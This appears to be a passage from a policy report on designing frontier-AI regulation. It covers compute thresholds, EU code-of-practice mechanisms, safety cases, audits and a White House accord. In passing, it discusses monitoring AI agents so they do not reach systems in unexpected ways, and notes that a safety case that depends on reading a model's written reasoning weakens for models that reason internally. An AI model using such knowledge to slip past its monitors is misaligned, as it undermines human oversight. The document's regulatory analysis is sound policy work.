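The EU has the kind of power that California's legislators removed. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of law that the Commission adopts on its own authority. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

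The Commission has had this power since August 2024, but the July 2026 consolidated text still had 10^25. That number dates from the political agreement on the Act in December 2023, so it had not changed in more than two and a half years.

A quick procedure puts a decision into effect sooner, but it doesn't help officials decide whether to raise the threshold because the number of large models is growing or lower it because algorithms are improving. The Commission may also feel less urgency to revise the threshold than California should, because it can correct the threshold's errors for individual models.

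The EU's technical standards have taken much longer. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the duties that depended on the standards. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested any standards by October 2026. If it asked in early 2027 and allowed the same two years, the standards would arrive in 2029 at the earliest. By then, any evaluation that the drafters named at the start might well be saturated.

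The code of practice filled this gap. Independent experts began work on it in the autumn of 2024 and finished in July 2025, two months late but just before the duties applied. A code can be written this quickly because companies don't have to sign it. Those that don't sign must show compliance in some other way, and they know less than signatories do about what the Commission will accept.

### Thresholds that adjust on their own

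A legislature could schedule its compute threshold to fall by a factor of three every January, to match the expected fall in the compute needed for a given capability. It would probably get the rate wrong, but even a wrong rate usually works better than a fixed threshold.

| True yearly fall | Fixed threshold after three years | Threshold cut threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 times too high | 3.4 times too low |
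| Threefold | 27 times too high | Correct |
| Sixfold | 216 times too high | 8 times too high |

Developers would also have almost as much certainty under indexing, because they would know every future threshold on the day the law passed. None of the four laws indexes its compute threshold. One difficulty is that legislators might not want to vote for a law that will reach many more companies each year. Another is that a schedule would fall behind if algorithms began to improve faster.

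An expiry date is a cruder device. It forces legislators to revisit the rule, but they can renew it unchanged, or fail to agree and leave a gap. They can reduce that risk by specifying a default, such as a threshold that drops to 10^25 after two years unless the legislature votes for something else. Anyone who wanted a higher threshold would then have to win a vote, because blocking one would let the drop go ahead.

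Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, not by a number. This definition does not go out of date, but it is hard to apply. A developer has to compare its unfinished model with competitors' models, which may improve before the training run ends. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, which rivals cannot compare with their own.

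A relative definition is also poorly suited to preventing a specific harm, because a dangerous model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any safer. It is much better suited to duties that make sense only for the leading developers, such as reporting new kinds of capability. The Act's presumption at 10^25 operations removes some of the vagueness, since developers can count their operations, but it also reintroduces a number that somebody has to revise.

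### Should the American threshold move to 10^25?

When Anthropic backed SB 53, it described the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models, according to 凤凰网. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

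By October, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress. Politico obtained a copy, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill contained sensible policies (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected on 17 October that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

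On 30 November, Sacks objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and smaller developers would find compliance costs harder to absorb than established ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the first part of this argument, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. Sacks's figure may still be right for the largest models from other companies, but a gap in compute does not show an equal gap in capability.

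The worry about smaller companies is stronger. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $10 million, falling to $2.5 million after four years, which many startups could afford. A revenue test like California's would keep most of them out of the strictest duties, and Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. But the revenue test would not exempt a big retailer or bank that trained a modest model, because such companies easily exceed $500 million in revenue.

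Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP have had duties in Europe since August 2025, so a company that already complies there would have less to do to comply with a similar American law. A startup that sells only in the United States would bear the full cost of compliance.

Both sides have interests at stake. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that an open letter in November accused Anthropic of lobbying "for self-serving regulation". But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most.

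A faster way to revise rules would not settle the dispute over where to set the compute threshold. A threshold low enough to cover an efficient frontier model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP also covers a mediocre model that a less skilled company trained with the same compute. Six months after Anthropic began asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, no American legislature had adopted it.

### A federally maintained definition

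In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation proposed that the federal government set the definition instead of the states. Congress would tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, to write a "dynamic" definition in consultation with the private sector. CAISI would base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks in the law and update it regularly.

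This would keep state definitions from diverging and give the job to people who test models. California could also adopt the federal definition without a new federal mandate, because the Department of Technology must align its recommendations with a federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow, although the legislature would still have to vote on them.

The proposal is less clear about certainty, because developers often cannot know a model's capabilities in advance. The centre could reduce this problem by keeping a low compute threshold as a first filter. It would also need a way to replace saturated tests and the power to make developers submit models for testing.

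The Center for Data Innovation also wants the category to stay small, which could conflict with covering every dangerous model. Congress would have to tell the agency which aim comes first, or the agency would face the same dispute Anthropic and Sacks are having now.

Congress may not act soon. A revised FRONTIER Act, outlined in November, would set a federal minimum for AI safety law and add AI that builds its own successors as a category of catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues think this bill and others have some chance of passing, and point out that Congress can move quickly when it wants to. They still consider the states the best hope for fast action.

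### Speed without a published rule

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. This was the fastest intervention of the year, and it did not involve revising a rule. By comparison, California's yearly review will take a year from the law's first day just to produce a recommendation.

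An executive order of the same month had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, since OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

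This kind of discretion lets officials respond to unforeseen dangers and reverse a mistake within weeks. But without published criteria, developers cannot plan for officials' decisions, courts have little basis for reviewing them, and outsiders cannot tell whether they were made for safety or political reasons. Hashim and colleagues accept that the executive branch can move very quickly, but they call its present state "capricious" and think relying on it would be unwise.

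California's proposed shutdown power is somewhat narrower. It would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). A developer would therefore usually have a chance to act before the state did.

A legislature could narrow such a power further without slowing it much. It could list the grounds for an emergency order, require written reasons within a few days, and make the order expire after 30 days unless the agency proposes a rule that applies to everyone. The June restrictions would have fitted within the 30 days, but the Commerce Department would have had to explain them while they were still in force.

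## Which requirements should be fixed and which left open?

Legislators can fix some of a law's requirements, leave others open and combine the two approaches within a single duty, as most proposals for frontier AI already do. Deciding how to treat each requirement is the hard part.

### How specific a requirement should be

Schuett and colleagues propose a procedure with two steps. Policymakers first decide how specific a requirement should be at most, then decide who should supply the detail. Four questions set the upper limit:

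- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do the companies' incentives match the aim of the requirement?

A specific rule can be justified when a risk is well understood and has a known remedy. The case for specific rules is also stronger when there is a strong need for certainty or when incentives are poorly aligned.

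The details of a requirement can come from the legislature, an agency or a standards body. Schuett and colleagues would assign them to whichever of these has the expertise and information, can update the text often enough and has suitable incentives. A higher body should delegate only if it can oversee the lower one or take the task back. For example, a statute could require developers to secure their model weights, an agency could specify which attackers developers must be able to resist, and a standards body could describe suitable access controls.

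They applied the procedure to nine practices that the UK government listed before its 2023 AI Safety Summit.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to capability levels | Low | Companies, with regulators overseeing them |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Low, even in voluntary standards | Companies |
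| Reporting information about models | High | Regulators |
| Security, including protection of weights | Medium | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | High for ordinary software flaws, lower for flaws in models | Regulators for software; standards bodies and companies for models |
| Identifying AI-generated material | Fairly high | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
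| Research on AI risks | Low, but higher for giving outside researchers access | Government institutes outline the areas; researchers choose the methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Low | Standards bodies set objectives; companies choose techniques |
| Controls on training data | Low | Mostly companies; standards bodies can recommend practices |

Schuett and colleagues call the framework coarse and are unsure about many of the exact positions. Most of their results have held up since 2024. For example, they warned that specific rules on evaluations could quickly become obsolete, and models have since gone from low to near-perfect scores on several prominent tests in little more than a year.

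Their conclusion about AI-generated material is more doubtful. They favour fairly specific requirements because standards bodies can adapt existing work, such as standards for recording where a file came from. But they acknowledge that watermarks do not reliably survive tampering. A rule about how to format records of a file's origin would probably last longer than one that required a particular watermarking technique.

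### Turning accepted arguments into rules

Schuett and colleagues expect regulation of frontier AI to become more rule-based as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction. It began with specific requirements for power plants, but these were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island, so from the 1990s regulators moved towards principles.

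Buhl and colleagues suggest making the change gradually. Regulators would use safety cases for the most capable models, identify the practices that worked, and turn them into precise rules for later models of similar capability. Developers at the frontier would still have to make their own arguments.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. The developer's safety case relies on a filter, identity checks for users who ask about certain topics, and staff who respond to alerts within an hour. The regulator accepts the case and spends a year watching how the safeguards perform. It then requires the same three safeguards for other models up to that level of capability, and the developers of those models no longer need to write a full safety case.

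Conversion saves the most money when many companies reach a capability level after the leaders do. In the earlier hypothetical cost comparison, each version of a rule paid for itself after about 25 uses. If 40 models a year reached a level that the frontier had already passed, a rule for that level would pay for itself in under eight months.

A later model can have similar capabilities and still need different safeguards. If the original safety case relied on reading the model's written reasoning, its argument would be weaker for a model that does more of its reasoning internally. Attackers will also have had longer to study the safeguards. A safety case has to state the conditions under which its argument holds, so the regulator could copy those conditions into the rule and exclude any model that does not meet them.

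The regulator may also have been wrong to accept the original case. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. If a rule is based on a flawed safety case, a mistake that affected one model spreads to every developer that follows the rule. Regulators therefore have good reason to wait for evidence from real use before turning a safety case's argument into a rule, and to give the rule an expiry date.

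### A fixed trigger with an open duty

The most common approach combines a numerical threshold for who is covered with an open duty for what they must do. The EU's AI Act does this, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers can tell early whether they are covered, and the duty can still apply when they change how they build models.

An ageing trigger that covers too many models creates a lot of work, because someone has to judge how each developer meets an open duty. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

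They also wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If each person worked 220 days a year and each model took 500 staff-days to review, 100 people could review 44 models a year. Reviewing 200 models would take about 455 people. The 500-day figure is a guess, but a trigger that covers too many models could leave the regulator with too little time for the dangerous ones.

Legislators can reduce this problem with two triggers. Developers whose models exceed a low compute threshold could be required to submit only a short notification with basic test results. The regulator could then apply the open duty to models that look dangerous.

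### An open duty with an approved method

A law can also leave a requirement open and approve one way of meeting it. Cautious companies follow the approved method, while others can try something new if they prove that it works. New Zealand's building code worked this way.

When an approved method goes out of date, the result may be worse than with an ordinary outdated rule. If the law treats using the method as conclusive proof of compliance, a developer can use a safeguard widely known to be broken and still be legally protected.

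It therefore matters how much protection the approved method gives. Conclusive protection gives a developer nearly as much certainty as a fixed rule, but the regulator cannot act until someone withdraws the approval. A rebuttable presumption lets the regulator show that the method no longer works for a particular model. A time limit is a useful compromise. For example, a developer that used an approved filter could be safe from penalties for 12 months, after which the regulator would have to retest the filter before renewing its approval.

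### A fixed floor with an open duty above it

If a law combines fixed and open requirements, every developer must take certain minimum steps and do whatever else is needed to keep the risk acceptable. For example, the law could require developers to log who accesses a model's weights and to protect the weights against the attackers they are likely to face.

The floor gives inspectors something they can check even if they cannot judge the developer's wider argument. It also limits the damage from a bad argument. If a developer wrongly concludes that nobody wants to steal its model, it still has to keep the logs, which may reveal a theft.

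Companies may treat the minimum safeguards as all that the law requires. To prevent this, the law can state that meeting the minimum does not prove compliance with the wider duty. This is the main legal difference between a minimum and an approved method, which does count towards compliance. The same list of safeguards could serve as either, so drafters need to say which they intend.

The fixed minimum requirements should include only measures that are likely to keep helping and that would impose little burden if they stopped helping. Access logs meet both conditions, unlike compulsory maps of a model's internal features.

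### How the EU code combines them

The EU's code of practice contains all three combinations. The think tank interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* presents the code as a middle course between rules that are too specific and rules that are too vague. The AI Act sets broad duties, and the code describes one way to meet them.

Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to its objectives as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Commission can therefore still object if a signatory's methods have become inadequate, even though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes signing as bringing a presumption of conformity.

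A signatory to the code has to write a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, justifies them and describes the safeguards for each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. These forecasts could give the regulator time to prepare. The company chooses the tiers, but the code requires it to finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

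The code handles technical change mainly through the phrase "state of the art". It says appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer with a weak model might therefore need only a simple test. The code also recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

The same approach applies to how hard developers must try to bring out a model's abilities in a test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories to the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model. Suppose a developer tests a model with a budget of 100,000 tokens per task, and a year later attackers routinely use a million. The old test would still satisfy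 a statute that fixed the budget at 100,000, but under the code the developer would need a larger budget for its next evaluation.

The code also partly addresses inconclusive tests. If a signatory cannot determine that the risks are acceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. But the signatory sets the criteria for what is acceptable, so the regulator needs enough expertise to challenge lenient criteria.

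The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped fixed performance indicators and made the reporting duties more specific instead. This fits Schuett and colleagues' view that reporting requirements can be made specific earlier than evaluation requirements.

The code's rule on outside testing is close to Buhl and colleagues' idea of reusing accepted arguments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have independent experts assess a model unless they have already shown it to be comparably safe or cannot find suitable experts after reasonable efforts. The first exception avoids repeated work, but the second is more worrying because experts may be hardest to find for the newest risks.

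One of the code's rules can adjust without being amended. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since thieves would gain little by stealing it. As the best downloadable models improve, more models become exempt.

The drafters still wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They recommended that the AI Office issue guidance between reviews. Even a "state of the art" requirement needs this kind of updating, because someone has to tell developers when an accepted method is no longer good enough.

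### Five questions for sorting requirements

The evidence on thresholds, tests and older industries suggests five questions for deciding how much of a requirement to fix.

If a required number or technique will stop tracking the risk before officials can revise it, the law should leave it open or set a schedule for changing it.

Whether a requirement should be fixed depends partly on whether outsiders can observe compliance. They can easily prove that a developer missed a deadline, but it is harder to prove that its argument about risk is weak. If legislators leave a duty open, they should at least fix which records the developer has to keep and who can see them.

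A fixed minimum is useful when the harm would be permanent. A developer cannot recall weights that thieves have copied, for example, though it can withdraw a faulty filter. When the harm would be permanent, the developer should also have to prove that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the only possible mistake is in the rule itself, and the rule would be easy to repeal, legislators can reasonably try it.

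A regulator can judge five developers individually but not 500, so rules become more attractive as more companies reach a given capability.

How much to leave open depends partly on the regulator's expertise. A regulator without experts could approve bad methods, as New Zealand's councils did with leaky buildings. It should start with duties it can check from records, and hire experts before it relies heavily on safety cases.

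The table applies these questions to six requirements. The ratings are judgements about conditions in late 2026.

| Requirement | Speed of shift | Can outsiders observe compliance? | Can an error be undone? | Companies covered | Regulator's ability | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | Fast | Partly, from developers' figures | Not if a dangerous model escapes review | Few now, many later | High | Fix a low number, schedule its changes and allow officials to designate other models |
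| Test for a dangerous capability | Fast | The score, but not how hard the developer tried | Not if the model's weights are public | Few at the frontier | Low | Fix the subject and the burden of proof; leave the test open |
| Safeguards against misuse | Fast | Partly, by attacking them | Often, if the developer controls access | Few at the frontier, many behind it | Low | Open duty at the frontier; approved methods for later models |
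| Protection of weights | Medium | Yes, by inspection | No | Few | Medium, with help from security agencies | Fixed floor with an open duty above it |
| Independent audit | Slow | Yes | Yes, by repeating it | Few | Medium | Fix the frequency, independence and access; leave the methods open |
| Incident reporting | Slow for deadlines, faster for kinds of incident | Late reports, yes; missing ones, rarely | Yes | Potentially all developers | High | Fix the deadline; let an agency extend the list of incidents |

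The answers to these questions sometimes conflict, and that is when combining fixed and open requirements is most useful. Tests for dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly, which favours leaving them open. But the consequences of wrongly passing a model can be permanent, which favours a strict rule. Legislators can let the developer choose the test but prohibit release until the developer's evidence is good enough.

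Incident reporting is the easiest of the six requirements to fix in law, but California's definitions were too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in, and no agency could widen them. The definition should err on the side of including too much, because an unnecessary report takes a few hours of staff time, while a missing report can cause a warning to be missed.

### The White House accord

In late September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to several. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls.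 By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The accord fixes the dates but leaves the technical content open. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This requirement describes what the controls should achieve but not how, and it would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Leaving the method open is sensible because methods of monitoring AI agents change within months.

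The White House calls the standards "minimum internal standards", though, which suggests that each company will write its own rather than meet a fixed minimum. Six companies could then have six different minimums, and the company with the weakest standards would comply as fully as the one with the strongest.

The accord also does too little to make compliance observable. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on time and wait years for a report. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, it could leave the choice of controls open but require companies to monitor every agent that can reach sensitive systems, and set a deadline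 for auditors to report to the government.

### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois comes closer to the design in the table. Its law sets how often audits take place and requires independent auditors, but lets developers choose their safeguards. The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028.

Other states considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. CSIS reports that California's legislators added a third-party evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York removed a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Both states now ask developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

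The later start in Illinois gives auditors time to prepare, whereas the accord's signatories had four weeks from the announcement to hire an auditor. ARI says that an independent private market for audits does not yet exist, so the government should do them first and gradually hand them over to private firms it has approved.

An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a developer with lenient thresholds could pass every year. To prevent that, the state would need a minimum standard for frameworks or reviewers with authority to question the thresholds.

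A yearly audit may also come too late for individual models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an audit each January would have examined both only after the public had used them for months. Yearly audits suit a company's monitoring, staffing and record-keeping, which change more slowly than its models. Illinois could add a review before release whenever a developer's own tests show that a model has reached a new tier of risk.
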